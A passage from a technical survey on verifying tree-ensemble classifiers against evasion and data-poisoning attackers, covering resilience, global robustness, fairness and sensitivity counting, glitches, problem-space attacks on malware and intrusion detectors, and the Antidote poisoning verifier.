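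In one definition, two people are similar if they differ slightly in some numerical features or differ in a sensitive category such as gender, but not both. An attacker who can make either of two changes can be described in the same way. In silva's analysis of the random forest for census data, 91.7% of people kept their label when the category changed, 85.4% when the numbers changed slightly, and 77.5% when either change was allowed.

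Another definition sets limits that depend on the person's age. Two people aged 37 or under are similar if their ages differ by at most 2.63 years, while for two people over 37 the limit is 5.26 years. This resembles the condition of a rewriting rule, which also depends on the feature's current value.

The paper also adds an abstract domain for categories stored as 0-or-1 columns. This domain allows only combinations with exactly one column set to 1. A box that lets each column vary between 0 and 1 also contains a person with no category. For example, if a tree gives a different label only when the columns for "white" and "black" are both 0, the box causes a false alarm that the new domain avoids. The paper's own example of a false alarm is wrong, because its forest does give white and black people different labels.

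According to the paper, silva can handle other definitions of similarity if the user provides a domain that covers them, and it remains complete if the domain represents them exactly. A finite list of boxes does this for rule-based attackers. None of the paper's definitions involves a budget, so its experiments show that the framework is flexible but don't test it on this kind of attacker.

### Conditions on several features

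The original argument is stronger for attackers who go beyond the published rules. For example, if the loan applicant can forge a payslip only after claiming to be self-employed, the rule that changes her income depends on another feature.

If the condition is a box, such as "self-employed and under 40", each sequence of rules still produces a box. However, the order of the rules now matters, and the verifier can no longer add up the costs of the features separately. For the census costs and a budget of 80, about 7.6 million sequences use the whole budget, compared with 285 combinations when order doesn't matter. Many sequences may produce the same box, but finding and merging the duplicates also takes time. An SMT solver doesn't have to list the sequences, because it can include the condition in each of the 16 steps.

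### Relations between features

A solver can express an attacker who must keep loan payments at or below income. A version of silva with octagons could too, but a tool that accepts only boxes can't express this constraint exactly.

Jain, Cascioli and colleagues ran into this problem with Veritas in *Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (2024). Their ensembles choose actions for systems such as a robot, and they wanted to prove that these actions never lead to an unsafe state. This required linear constraints and combinations of them with "or". The original Veritas method can reject forbidden boxes through a user-supplied function, but the multiclass version accepted only box constraints.

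Veritas searches a box of inputs, but adding trees to the ensemble lets it handle constraints that a box can't express. If an input violates a constraint, an extra tree subtracts so much from the score of the class under test that the ensemble can't predict that class. Veritas therefore finds no solution among the forbidden inputs. For constraints joined by "or", an additional 0-or-1 variable for each constraint indicates whether it holds, and further trees apply the penalty if none of them does.

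The method can need many extra trees because, for whole-number features, it adds one for each combination of values that violates the constraint. If payments and income each range from 0 to 100, the rule that payments can't exceed income requires 5,050 trees. For the census attacker, a user could add four counters and encode the budget in the same way, but this would take 21,924 trees, and checking the 285 boxes separately would be much simpler.

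For real-valued features, the method divides the input space at the ensemble's thresholds and penalises any region in which no input satisfies the constraint. All inputs in a region get the same prediction, so a single constraint needs no finer division. With several constraints, the encoding can be inexact, although Jain and colleagues state that it is exact. For example, no input satisfies both y = x + 1 and y = x + 2, but a region may contain some inputs that satisfy the first equation and others that satisfy the second. The method checks each equation separately, so it doesn't penalise the region. This can cause false alarms but not missed violations.

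Even with the extra trees, Jain and colleagues found that Veritas was at least ten times as fast as Z3 and Gurobi on all but the smallest problems, where Gurobi was competitive. They don't report the timings for Z3 or Gurobi. Their ensembles had 5 to 30 trees, so the result may not carry over to larger ones.

### Changes that cost nothing

The proof that A(x) is a finite union of boxes requires every change to have a positive cost. But a spammer may be able to add or remove any number of hashtags at no cost. If a free change adds exactly 1 to a feature and can be repeated without limit, the attack set contains infinitely many separate points, and no fixed number of steps reaches them all.

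Some free changes are still easy to describe. If the spammer can add any amount from 0 to 1 each time, repeated changes can reach every value above the starting point, and these values form a single interval. A free change with fixed steps and an upper limit can also be manageable, because the attacker can reach only finitely many values.

An arbitrary program can contain loops for which no such description is known. TreeCert's approach still works because widening lets the analysis finish even when the attacker's loop doesn't. For the feature that rises by 1 each time, the analysis would show that its value never falls below the starting point. This proves stability if all inputs with higher values get the same label, but it could cause false alarms if the model treats the values the attacker can reach differently from those in between.

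## Guarantees that do not depend on a fixed starting input

Most of the methods described so far determine what an attacker can do to a given input x. The model's score is then the share of test set inputs on which it is robust. This score doesn't cover inputs outside the test set. It also assumes that the attacker can't influence the starting input, but a spammer can write fifty messages and send whichever is easiest to disguise.

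*Beyond Robustness* (Calzavara et al.) illustrates the sampling problem with a small tree and two test sets of ten points each. The sets are almost the same, and the tree's accuracy is 0.9 on both, but its robustness is 0.7 on one and 0.4 on the other, where more points happen to lie near a threshold.

### Resilience

Calzavara and colleagues define a stricter property, resilience, to reduce this dependence on the sample. The user chooses a neighbourhood N(x), such as all inputs within an L∞ distance ε of x. A classifier is resilient on x if it is robust on x and stable on every input in N(x). The correct label needs to be known only for x.

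Suppose an attacker can change one feature of the example tree's input by up to 1. The tree is robust on (7,8), whose correct label is −1, because the attacker can lower x1 only to 6 and raise x2 only to 9. With ε = 1, the tree is not resilient on (7,8), because the neighbourhood includes (6,8), from which the attacker can reach (5,8) and get +1. With ε = 0.5, x1 is at least 6.5 throughout the neighbourhood, and the tree is resilient.

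Resilience covers small differences between the test set and the inputs that might have replaced it, but not a spammer who can start from any message.

### Resilience as robustness against a stronger attacker

Calzavara and colleagues write that existing robustness verifiers can't in general prove resilience on their own, because N(x) contains infinitely many inputs. However, these verifiers can prove resilience for common attackers.

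For an L∞ attacker with limit k and an L∞ neighbourhood N(x) of size ε, resilience at x is the same as robustness against an L∞ attacker with limit k + ε. If the prediction changed anywhere inside N(x), the inputs next to the decision boundary would be unstable, so resilience requires a single label throughout N(x) and at every input the attacker can reach from N(x). These are all the inputs within k + ε of x. Resilience can therefore be checked exactly with silva or any other complete box verifier.

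The attacker in the *Beyond Robustness* experiments can change only one feature, by up to k. The inputs it can reach from N(x) form one box per feature, where that feature can move by up to k + ε and the others by up to ε. For (7,8) with k = 1 and ε = 0.5, the two boxes are [5.5, 8.5] × [7.5, 8.5] and [6.5, 7.5] × [6.5, 9.5]. The tree labels every input in both boxes −1. The datasets had between 8 and 48 features, so a verifier would need to check at most 48 boxes per input.

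The shortcut can raise false alarms if the neighbourhood varies a feature that the attacker can't change. For example, if a loan model tests whether age is at most 42, applicants aged 42 and 43 may get different answers. A box that contains both ages then has two labels, even though both predictions are stable because neither applicant can alter their recorded age.

### Symbolic attacks

*Beyond Robustness* maps where attacks are possible, using only the model and the threat model. Each entry in the analysis, called a symbolic attack, has a region of original inputs, a region that contains their altered versions, and a cost. Each feature has a fixed cost to alter. The user can then compare any test set with the same map.

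Suppose each feature costs 1 to change and the budget is 1. The example tree's first test, x2 ≤ 10, produces four symbolic attacks:

| Result of the test | x2 before | x2 after | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| passes | at most 10 | unchanged | 0 |
| passes | above 10, up to 11 | above 9, up to 10 | 1 |
| fails | above 10 | unchanged | 0 |
| fails | above 9, up to 10 | above 10, up to 11 | 1 |

The analysis passes these entries down the tree, narrowing their regions and tracking the attack's cost at each test. An attacker who lowers x2 at a cost of 1 has no budget left to change x1, so the analysis doesn't create an entry in which both features change.

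At the leaves, the analysis looks for inputs that reach one leaf unaltered and can reach a leaf with a different label at some cost. An unaltered input reaches B2 if x1 > 5 and x2 ≤ 10, and an attacker can move an input into B3 if x2 is above 9. The overlap of these two regions is unstable. The whole tree has four unstable regions:

- x1 above 4 and up to 5, with x2 ≤ 10
- x1 above 5 and up to 6, with x2 ≤ 10
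- x2 above 9 and up to 10, with x1 > 5
- x2 above 10 and up to 11, with x1 > 5

The tree is stable everywhere else. To check resilience, the verifier tests whether N(x) intersects any of these regions.

An ensemble's prediction can change only if the output of at least one tree changes. The ensemble analysis therefore starts with the symbolic attacks of the individual trees. It discards a symbolic attack if the ensemble gives the same label to the whole region before and after the attack, and keeps it if the labels certainly differ. Otherwise, it splits the symbolic attack into smaller ones and tries again. The user can stop at any time and treat all remaining regions as unstable, which is sound but may underestimate resilience.

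On the diabetes data, a forest of 9 trees of depth 3 took seconds to analyse, while one with 17 trees took about 16 minutes on 20 threads. Preliminary tests suggested that the analysis might not scale to MNIST. Box verifiers have handled much larger forests on MNIST, so the enlarged boxes may be more practical for checking resilience. However, they also reach more leaves.

### How far resilience fell below robustness

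The table shows results for forests of 9 trees with depth 3. The ranges give the lowest and highest possible resilience. The lower end is the share of test inputs on which the analysis proved resilience. The upper end is the share for which the model was robust on all 100 random neighbours that Calzavara and colleagues drew and checked with an exact robustness verifier.

| Dataset, ε | Ordinary forest: robustness | Ordinary forest: resilience | Treant forest: robustness | Treant forest: resilience |
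|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes, 0.01 | 0.656 | 0.617–0.623 | 0.740 | 0.688–0.695 |
| Cod-RNA, 0.01 | 0.677 | 0.605–0.625 | 0.714 | 0.697–0.698 |
| Breast cancer, 0.05 | 0.941 | 0.889–0.933 | 0.956 | 0.867–0.889 |
| Sensorless, 0.03 | 0.992 | 0.905–0.942 | 0.999 | 0.993 |

On the breast cancer data, the Treant forest, which is trained to withstand attacks, has higher robustness than the ordinary forest but at best equal resilience.

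The largest drop was on a single ordinary tree of depth 5, trained on Sensorless, which had a robustness of 0.933 but a resilience of only about 0.40. The original score can still be correct. The attacker could change every feature in these experiments, so the lower score is the tree's robustness against a somewhat stronger attacker, and it depends on the user's choice of ε.

Robustness also varied when only the sample changed. For forests of 7 trees, Calzavara and colleagues replaced every test input with a random neighbour, repeated this 100 times, and compared the best and worst scores. Robustness varied by up to 0.07 and accuracy by up to 0.04. The 0.07 difference was on the diabetes data, whose test set has only about 154 inputs, so it amounts to 11 of them.

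### Global robustness and the extra label

Resilience still depends on a test set, though less than robustness does. Global robustness applies to all inputs. The simplest version would require any two inputs within a given distance to get the same label. A useful classifier can't do this on continuous data, because inputs on opposite sides of a decision boundary can be arbitrarily close together.

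Leino and colleagues solved this problem for neural networks by adding a label that means "no reliable answer". Two nearby inputs must then get the same label unless at least one gets the extra label. Calzavara and colleagues show that their map of unstable regions can turn any classifier into a globally robust one. The new classifier keeps the old prediction in regions that the analysis proved stable and returns the extra label everywhere else. The example tree would still label (7,8) as −1, but it would return the extra label for (6,8).

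The extra label reduces the number of useful answers. The ordinary diabetes forest in the table is correct on 74.7% of the test inputs. With the extra label, it would give a correct answer on 63.0%. Some refusals are unnecessary, since an exact verifier found the forest robust on 65.6%.

The guarantee also permits an attack that replaces an answer with a refusal. An attacker who starts from (7,8) can lower x1 to 6, and the classifier then returns "no reliable answer" instead of −1. The attacker may gain little if an employee reviews these cases, but the attack succeeds if a spam filter delivers every message that gets this result.

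Resilience can be measured on an existing model without changing it, but this form of global robustness applies only to models that can return the extra label.

### Sensitivity is a question about pairs

*Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles* calls an ensemble sensitive to a chosen set of features if two inputs that differ only in those features can produce outputs that differ by more than a chosen margin. The user can limit how far apart the two inputs may be. If the chosen feature is gender, such a pair shows that two otherwise identical people can get substantially different scores.

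The example tree is sensitive to x1 because (5,8) and (6,8) get different labels. A query around (6,11) wouldn't reveal this, because it only covers inputs with x2 = 11, where the label stays +1 whatever value the attacker gives x1.

A global search must therefore let both inputs vary while keeping their other features equal, here with the condition x2 = x2′. This links the inputs, so the permitted pairs don't form a box, even if each input can lie anywhere. A user can express the problem in SMT with two copies of the model and an equation for each shared feature. A verifier that accepts only one input and an attack set around it can't express the problem as a single query.

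According to *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles*, Ahmad and others proved in 2025 that finding such a pair is NP-hard. Their tool could find sensitive pairs in reasonably large ensembles by encoding the search in pseudo-Boolean constraints, which are linear inequalities over variables that are either 0 or 1.

A pair can be valid for the solver but impossible in practice. For example, a solver might show that a loan model treats 20-year-old men and women with 30 years of work experience differently. Varshney and others addressed this with a version that looks for pairs close to the data distribution. It also accepts models with more than two classes, and Kumar reports that it scales to ensembles of 800 trees.

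Excluding unrealistic inputs also makes a model more likely to pass. Without such limits, a global requirement can be so strict that almost every model fails, and a yes-or-no answer is then little help in comparing them. Calzavara and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which Chen and others checked a similar property over the whole input space, and only the models they had trained to satisfy it passed.

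### Counting the violations

Two recent tools measure how much of the input space is affected. XCount, from *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles*, counts the cells into which the model's thresholds divide the input space. A cell is sensitive if another cell differs from it only in the chosen features, is at most d threshold crossings away, and has an output that differs by more than the margin.

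In the paper's example, two trees have thresholds of 3 and 4 on one feature and 2 and 3 on another, which gives nine cells. The first feature is the sensitive one, d is 1 and the margin is 80. The outputs of two neighbouring cells, −15 and 70, differ by 85. No other pair exceeds the margin, so the count is 2 out of 9.

XCount uses decision diagrams, which are graphs that ask a series of yes-or-no questions and end in a value. Each question is one of the model's threshold tests. The method works as follows:

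1. Choose two possible settings of the sensitive feature's tests that differ in at most d tests.
2. Remove the branches of each tree that these settings make unreachable.
3. Build a diagram for the difference between the two outputs, using only the tests on the other features.
4. Mark every combination of answers for which the difference exceeds the margin, and count them.
5. Repeat this for all other pairs of settings and combine the results.

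A cell can appear in the results for several pairs, so adding the totals for each pair would count it more than once. XCount instead keeps a random sample of the sensitive cells, removes duplicates, and estimates the total from the sample. In the experiments, the method guaranteed an error of at most 10% with at least 90% probability.

The experiments included 3,194 problems with 10 to 100 trees of depth 3 to 6. XCount solved 1,552 of them within 30 minutes and 4 GB of memory. The best general-purpose counter solved 721, and the method that used a single diagram for the whole problem solved 153. XCount solved fewer than half of the problems with more than 400 thresholds.

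The number of sensitive cells doesn't show how much of the input space is sensitive, because cells differ in size. In the example above, one sensitive cell covers values from 3 to 4 of the first feature and the other covers all values below 3, but each counts as one. The paper suggests that a regulator could limit sensitivity to 1% of the input space. A count of cells can't show whether a model meets that limit unless the cells' sizes are also measured.

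The distance d has a similar problem because it depends on where the model's thresholds are. Crossing one threshold might change age by one year in one model and ten years in another. To compare models trained with different amounts of regularisation (a penalty that discourages complex models), the paper therefore divided the input space using the thresholds of all the models. Stronger regularisation led to fewer sensitive cells. But the margin was the same for all models, so if regularisation also made the leaf values smaller, fewer pairs would exceed the margin for that reason alone.

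*Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles* presents BoxQTE, which estimates the share of inputs, measured by volume, that get the same label as every similar input with a different value for the sensitive feature. The user can allow small differences in the other features and restrict the test to predictions above a chosen confidence.

BoxQTE uses an SMT solver on two copies of the model to find a violating pair of inputs. The two inputs lie in two of the ensemble's boxes, each of which has a constant output. BoxQTE can therefore calculate the whole part of the first box from which a permitted change leads to the second, and record it as unfair. It then excludes that pair of boxes and searches for another violating pair.

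The user can stop BoxQTE early and still get valid bounds. Suppose it has fully examined 60% of the input space and found that 3% of the whole space is unfair. The remaining 40% could be entirely fair or entirely unfair, so the fair portion is between 57% and 97% of the space.

On boosted models with 50 trees of depth 3, BoxQTE found the exact share in all 25 tests, in an average of 131 seconds. A more general method repeatedly divides the input space and searches each part for violations. Its best version finished 9 of the tests within the 10-minute limit. The number of box pairs can grow exponentially with ensemble size, so larger models remain difficult to handle.

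BoxQTE can also find very rare violations. In a test of fairness with respect to age on a German credit dataset, only about 0.04% of the input space was unfair. The most successful of four fairness testing tools found 1,930 unfair inputs in an hour. BoxQTE mapped the unfair regions in 27 seconds, then drew almost a million examples from them in another 5 seconds.

Neither tool measures how many real people are affected. Applicants aren't spread evenly across the input space, so the unfair 0.04% might contain none of a bank's customers or many of them.

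### Glitches

A model can be unstable near a threshold without being faulty. If a university accepts applicants above a certain grade, two almost identical applicants on either side of that grade must get different decisions. Chandra and colleagues therefore look for a more suspicious pattern, which they call a glitch, such as a model that rejects students with grades of 8.6 and 8.7 but accepts one with 8.65.

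A glitch consists of three inputs that differ in only one feature. The output for the middle input is either higher than both outer outputs or lower than both. The magnitude of the glitch is the smaller of the two changes in output, divided by the distance between the outer inputs. If acceptance counts as 1 and rejection as 0, the grade example has a magnitude of 1 / 0.1 = 10.

The example tree is unstable near its thresholds but has no glitches, because its label changes at most once as either feature increases. More generally, a model can't have a glitch in a feature if its output never falls as that feature increases.

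Chandra and colleagues used the clique method's program to search for attacks around 2,200 test inputs of a published boosted model, and found 258 attacks. In 35 cases, the nearby training data contained both labels, so a change of prediction was unsurprising. In 137 cases the nearby data had only one label, and in 86 there were too few nearby data to judge. A user who treated every unstable input as a fault would therefore count some ordinary decision boundaries as faults.

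A glitch may not be an error. One glitch in the same model matched a rise and fall in the training data, so the model may have learned a real pattern. In a breast cancer model, however, the predicted risk fell and then rose again within a tiny range of a feature that measures dents in the outline of cells. Three oncologists independently confirmed that this was an anomaly.

Deciding whether an ensemble has a glitch is NP-complete, even if its trees have depth 4. The search covers the whole input space and compares three linked inputs, so, like a sensitivity check, it can't be a single query around a fixed x.

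### Physical rules for the whole input space

A global requirement can also come from knowledge of the subject, with no attacker involved. Kumar applied this idea to lateral spreading, in which an earthquake weakens the soil and the ground slides sideways towards a river bank or other open edge. The models use four features to predict whether a site will spread. The data cover 7,291 sites from the 2011 Christchurch earthquake.

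Kumar wrote four rules and used an SMT solver to check them over almost the full range of the data:

- **Groundwater:** if the groundwater is more than 5 m deep, the model must not predict spreading.
- **Shaking:** stronger shaking must not reduce the predicted risk.
- **Distance:** the model must not predict spreading more than 2.5 km from an open edge if the shaking is below 0.35 g.
- **Flat ground:** the distance rule must hold at least where the slope is below 0.1%.

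The groundwater, distance and flat-ground rules each require one label throughout a box, so VoTE and silva could check them too, using the box in place of an attack set. The shaking rule instead compares two inputs that are equal in every feature except shaking.

The table includes explainable boosting machines, which add up functions of one or two features each. In a monotone model, training forces the output to move in a fixed direction as certain features increase.

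| Model | Accuracy | Groundwater | Shaking | Distance | Flat ground |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 82.5% | violated | violated | violated | violated |
| Boosted trees, monotone in three features | 69.3% | violated | proved | violated | violated |
| Explainable boosting machine | 80.1% | violated | violated | violated | violated |
| Explainable boosting machine, monotone in all four features | 67.2% | violated | proved | proved | proved |

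Monotone training can't guarantee the groundwater rule, because it controls the direction the output moves but not its value at 5 m. The last model in the table broke this rule only narrowly, predicting a probability of 50.3% at a depth of 5.003 m. The ordinary boosted model broke it by much more, predicting a 91% probability of spreading for one site with groundwater at 5.65 m.

Checking the shaking rule directly on the monotone boosted model required two copies of the ensemble and took 480 seconds. Kumar also checked each of the 100 trees separately, which took 0.6 seconds in total. If no tree's output falls as shaking increases, their sum can't fall either. Separate checks work here because monotone training applies to every tree. In an ordinary ensemble, one tree's output might fall while another's rises by more, and the separate checks would report a violation that the ensemble as a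 whole does not have.

Compliance greatly reduced accuracy. None of the 33 models that Kumar trained was both fully compliant and more than 80% accurate. Some of the lost accuracy may have come from patterns in the Christchurch data that contradict the rules.

Some of the violations were in parts of the input space with very little training data. Only four training sites met the conditions of the distance rule, and none of them had spread, but the ordinary boosted model gave some inputs that met those conditions a spreading probability of at least 54%. A search limited to inputs that resemble the training data might have missed this error.

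## Attackers outside all of these threat models

The verifiers described so far need a row of numbers, a set of permitted changes to that row, and a trained model. But a malware author edits a program, which changes the numbers only indirectly. A spammer may spread one budget across a whole campaign, and other attackers add records to the training data before the model is trained. In some of these cases, existing methods suffice but nobody has written the software. In others, nobody knows enough about the attacker to specify the set of possible attacks.

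### Edits to programs and network traffic

A malware detector usually works on features that other software extracts from a program, such as the permissions it requests. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, call the real objects the problem space and the rows of numbers the feature space. The attacker has to edit the object, and there is usually no way to compute an object from a desired row of features. The edits have four kinds of limits:

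- **Available transformations:** the attacker may be able to add code but not remove it.
- **Preserved semantics:** the malware must still do its damage.
- **Plausibility:** the object must look normal to a person who inspects it.
- **Robustness to preprocessing:** the edit must survive steps such as the removal of unused code.

An edit often changes more features than the attacker intended. To add a call to a system function, for example, the attacker may also have to add parameters and import other code. Pierazzi and colleagues call the resulting changes side-effect features. These changes can raise or lower the classifier's score, and the same addition can have different side effects in different programs.

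Suppose, for example, that a network connection has 10 outgoing packets totaling 5,000 bytes, so the mean packet size is 500 bytes. The attacker can pad each packet with up to 100 bytes. This can raise the total to 6,000, but the mean is always a tenth of the total. Tree P labels a connection harmless only if the total is at most 5,200 and the mean is above 550. Tree Q uses only the mean and labels a connection harmless if the mean is above 550. Both trees label the original connection an attack.

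| Attack set given to the verifier | Tree P | Tree Q |
|---|---|---|
| Real edits: the mean is a tenth of the total | safe | attack |
| Box: total and mean move separately | false alarm | attack |
| Only the total moves | safe | "safe", but padding succeeds |

The false alarm occurs because the box contains a connection with a total of 5,000 and a mean of 600, which is impossible with 10 packets. A proof based on the box would still be valid, because the box contains every real edit. The last set leaves out every connection that padding can produce, so the proof for tree Q is correct for that set but doesn't apply to the attacker.

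Pierazzi and colleagues prove that a real attack can exist only if an attack exists in the feature space under the corresponding constraints. A verifier that finds no feature-space attack therefore rules out all real ones, provided that the constraints allow for every side effect. But a feature-space attack may match no real object, which is why, according to *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (2026), success rates measured on features systematically overestimate what attackers can achieve. Studies still often change features separately. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026), which includes tree models, does this and lists it as a limitation.

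In the padding example, the limitation comes from the tool. A solver can include the relation between total and mean, because it is linear when the number of packets is fixed. If the attacker can also add packets, the relation is no longer linear, because the total is the product of two variables, the mean and the number of packets. But the number of packets is an integer, so the user can run a separate linear query for each possible value.

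Programs are harder, because the limits on real edits generally have no closed form. But as with rewriting rules, verification is still sound if it checks a larger set that contains everything the attacker can produce. Pierazzi and colleagues built an attack on Android malware that only adds code, taken from harmless apps. Their features record whether an app contains certain components, so additions should only turn zeros into ones. A box in which every 0 may become 1 would then contain every app this attacker can produce, including any side effects of the added code. It would also contain a vast number of feature combinations that no app has, so false alarms would be likely. An attacker who removes or rewrites code would need a larger box.

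Constraints can make such a box smaller. *Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles* (2026) describes an exact search for the nearest input with a different prediction. The search can keep some features fixed, let others change in only one direction, and require the result to get a low score from an isolation forest, a set of random trees that gives outliers high scores. *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (2025) proposes learning the relations between features from data when nobody has specified them.

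These constraints suit a search for realistic attacks, where an overly strict constraint only makes the search miss some. In a proof, the same error can lead to a model being declared robust when a real attack exists, because attackers need not send traffic that resembles past traffic. The isolation forest is safe to include if the deployed system runs the same forest and blocks every input it scores as an outlier.

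Newer software can accept quite general attack sets. The certifier in *CERBO* (2026) takes any tree ensemble, a feasible set, a cost and a budget. But someone still has to work out the feasible set, which for real objects takes knowledge of the field. According to *CaFA* (2025), no known technique generates attacks on real objects across fields, so researchers keep developing new techniques for each field.

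Testing on real objects avoids feature rows that no real object could produce. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) modified actual programs and extracted their features again before testing a LightGBM detector. Such tests can find attacks but can't rule them out. They also need to check that the modified object still does harm. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) found this check missing from existing attacks of this kind on network detectors.

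### Exact search on an intrusion detector

Zaro (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, applied the MILP of Kantchelian and colleagues to a random forest with 100 trees and an XGBoost model with 300 trees of depth 8. Both models classify network connections as harmless or as attacks. Zaro set each model's alarm threshold so that about 1% of harmless connections would cause an alarm.

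The attacker could change 42 of the 82 features.

| Attacker can change (42) | Fixed (40) |
|---|---|
| number, size and timing of outgoing packets | statistics on the server's replies |
| duration, active periods and pauses | protocol and counts of TCP flags |
| sizes and rates for the whole connection | initial window sizes, ratio of incoming to outgoing traffic |

Each of the 42 features could move within its own interval. A typical feature could rise or fall by a factor of about 1.9 with a limit of 0.2, and about 5 with a limit of 0.5. The solver also kept whole-number features whole and each minimum, mean and maximum in the right order. Zaro tested up to 200 connections from each of six attack families, and repeated this with five random splits of the data.

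The table shows the share of attack connections that the model still detects whatever the attacker does within the box. Where there are two figures, the higher one counts undecided connections as detected.

| Model | Limit 0.2 | Limit 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 99.8–99.9% | 98.8–99.3% |
| XGBoost | 100.0% | 99.3–99.7% |

In all runs together, the solver found 55 successful evasions and left 49 connections undecided.

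The exact method found fewer evasions than a simpler search, which tries values on both sides of each threshold and lowered XGBoost's detection rate to 99.7% at a limit of 0.2. That would be impossible if both methods had used the same connections and stayed in the same box. The two samples may have differed, or the simpler search may have left the box when it reordered each minimum, mean and maximum after changing them.

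The box does not enforce many relations between features, such as bytes per second being equal to total bytes divided by duration. Zaro checked eight formulas of this kind on the connections that the simpler attacks produced. On average, 74% to 93% of the connections violated a given formula, depending on the attack and the limit. As in the padding example, the proofs still hold, but some of the 55 evasions may be impossible in practice.

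The 40 fixed features are a more serious problem. In a TCP connection, almost every packet carries an acknowledgement flag, so an attacker who sends more packets also raises a flag count that the box holds fixed. The server may also reply more often, which changes other fixed features. The proofs don't cover such connections because they lie outside the box. Zaro suggests, but hasn't checked, that the tree models may be so robust because many of their tests use the fixed features. If those features change as side effects, a real attacker might do much better than the table indicates.

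With one more constraint, a solver could link the flag count to the number of packets. A server's response to unusual traffic is harder to specify, and the user would have to measure it or allow for a wide range of responses.

### One budget for many inputs

The loss under attack is computed as if the attacker had a full budget for each test input, so it overstates the damage a spammer can do with one budget for a whole campaign.

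If the attacker wants to change as many predictions as possible, the user can compute the loss under attack from just the minimum cost of a successful attack on each input. Suppose five inputs have minimum costs of 2, 3, 5, 8 and 12. If the attacker has a budget of 12 for each input, all five attacks succeed and the loss is 1. If the attacker has a single budget of 12 for all five, the best strategy is to start with the lowest costs. The first three attacks cost 10 in total and the fourth would bring that to 18, so the loss is 0.6.

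In general, if the sorted costs are c₁ ≤ c₂ ≤ … and the budget is B, the attacker can change m predictions exactly when

c₁ + … + c_m ≤ B.

As before, inputs that the model already gets wrong have a cost of 0. The modified MILP of Chen and colleagues computes these minimum costs for ensembles, and a yes-or-no verifier can find them by binary search over the budget, so the missing part is a few lines of software. If a verifier gives only lower bounds on the costs, the sum still gives a sound upper bound on the number of changed predictions.

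Counting predictions can understate the damage if some are worth more than others. In *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, the attacker attacks only if the gain minus the cost reaches a chosen margin. In the example, suppose the attack that costs 12 brings in 100 and each of the others brings in 10. The attacker then earns 100 from one attack instead of 30 from three. Finding the most profitable selection of attacks is another knapsack problem.

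Adding up the costs also assumes that nothing the attacker buys for one attack helps with another. A spammer can use one rented server for thousands of messages. If the user counts the rent for every message, the total is too high, and a proof based on it may be false. With s such purchases, the user can go through all 2^s combinations, each time subtracting the price from the budget, recomputing the minimum costs with the purchased changes free, and sorting them again.

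Research on shared budgets has mostly dealt with other models. *Collective Robustness Certificates* (2023) concerns neural networks that make many predictions from a single graph, such as a network of linked documents. One altered graph determines all the predictions, so the attacker may have to choose between targets. *Localized Randomized Smoothing for Collective Robustness Certification* (2022) explains that counting the predictions that are individually robust ignores this. The rows of a table don't interact in this way once the model is trained, so it is enough to sort them by how much of the budget each attack needs.

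### Altered training data

An attacker who can add records to the training data can influence the model itself. *Proving Data-Poisoning Robustness in Decision Trees* (Drews, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2020) presents Antidote, which proves that such an attacker could not have changed a given prediction.

The user sets a limit n on how many training records the attacker may have added, but doesn't need to know which ones. The original data could be the full training set or any version of it with up to n records removed. A prediction is robust if training on each of these versions gives the same label.

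In an example from the paper, the training set has 13 points with one feature, seven labeled white and six labeled black. The best single test, x ≤ 10, puts seven white and two black points on the left and four black points on the right, so the tree labels the input 5 as white. If the attacker added up to two points, there are 92 possible original sets, and training a tree on each is easy. With 1,000 points and up to 10 additions, there are about 10^23 possible original sets.

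Antidote handles all these sets at once with abstract interpretation, using the training set together with the number n to represent them. It works as follows:

1. For each possible test, compute the best and worst score it could have after any n removals. Keep every test that might be the best one.
2. Follow only the branch that the input takes, and keep the training points that go the same way.
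3. Repeat both steps down to the chosen depth.
4. Compute the lowest and highest possible share of each class among the remaining points. If the lowest share of one class is above the highest share of every other, the prediction is robust.

In the example, x ≤ 10 remains a best test whichever two points are missing. The white share on the left side ranges from 5/7, if both missing points are white, to 1, if both are black. It is always above one half, so the label stays white.

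Antidote is sound but can raise false alarms, mainly when several tests might be the best. Suppose nine points remain, at most one is missing, and the tree could test the input 4 with either x ≤ 3 or x ≤ 4. Each test leaves five points on the input's side, and the two groups share only one point. If Antidote merges the two cases, it gets all nine points again, with up to five missing. It can also keep the cases separate, which is more accurate but takes more time and memory.

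Drews and colleagues tested trees of depth 1 to 4 on five datasets, the largest of which contains 13,007 images of the digits 1 and 7. They checked 100 predictions on a black-and-white version of these images, using trees of depth 3 and allowing for up to 64 added images (about 0.5% of the dataset).

| Cases | Proved robust | Average time | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged | 15 | 0.7 s | 150 MB |
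| Kept separate | 52 | 32 s | 1,650 MB |

At depth 4, the average time with separate cases rose to 933 seconds. With full greyscale values, Antidote proved 38 of 100 predictions robust at depth 2, again for up to 64 added images. These checks averaged about 800 seconds, and each covered more than 10^174 possible training sets. At depth 3, every check with separate cases exceeded the one-hour limit, even when only about 0.05% of the images could be malicious.

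The proofs hold for attackers who add records but not for those who change existing ones, because removing a changed record doesn't restore the original. They also cover only single trees trained with the simple algorithm that Antidote analyses. Verifiers for evasion attacks can't express these attackers because they take the trained model as given and have no description of how training produced it.

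The two kinds of proof can be combined. Suppose a verifier proves that the deployed tree is stable on x, and Antidote proves that the label of x doesn't depend on any added records. Then every input in A(x) gets the label that a tree trained on the original data would give to x. This works because the first proof holds for the deployed tree whether or not its training data was poisoned. If the owner retrains the tree on new data, both proofs have to be repeated.

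Antidote also checks each prediction separately. The 38 proofs all hold at the same time, since no set of up to 64 added images could change any of those labels. The other 62 predictions count as vulnerable even if no single set of additions could change them all. *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* (2025) addresses this problem for a different kind of classifier by searching for the single distribution of poisoned examples among the classes that could affect the most test inputs.

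### Attackers who learn from the model's answers

A fraudster can submit a transaction, see whether the detector blocks it, and use the result to choose the next attempt. An attacker with a copy of the model can do this millions of times in private.

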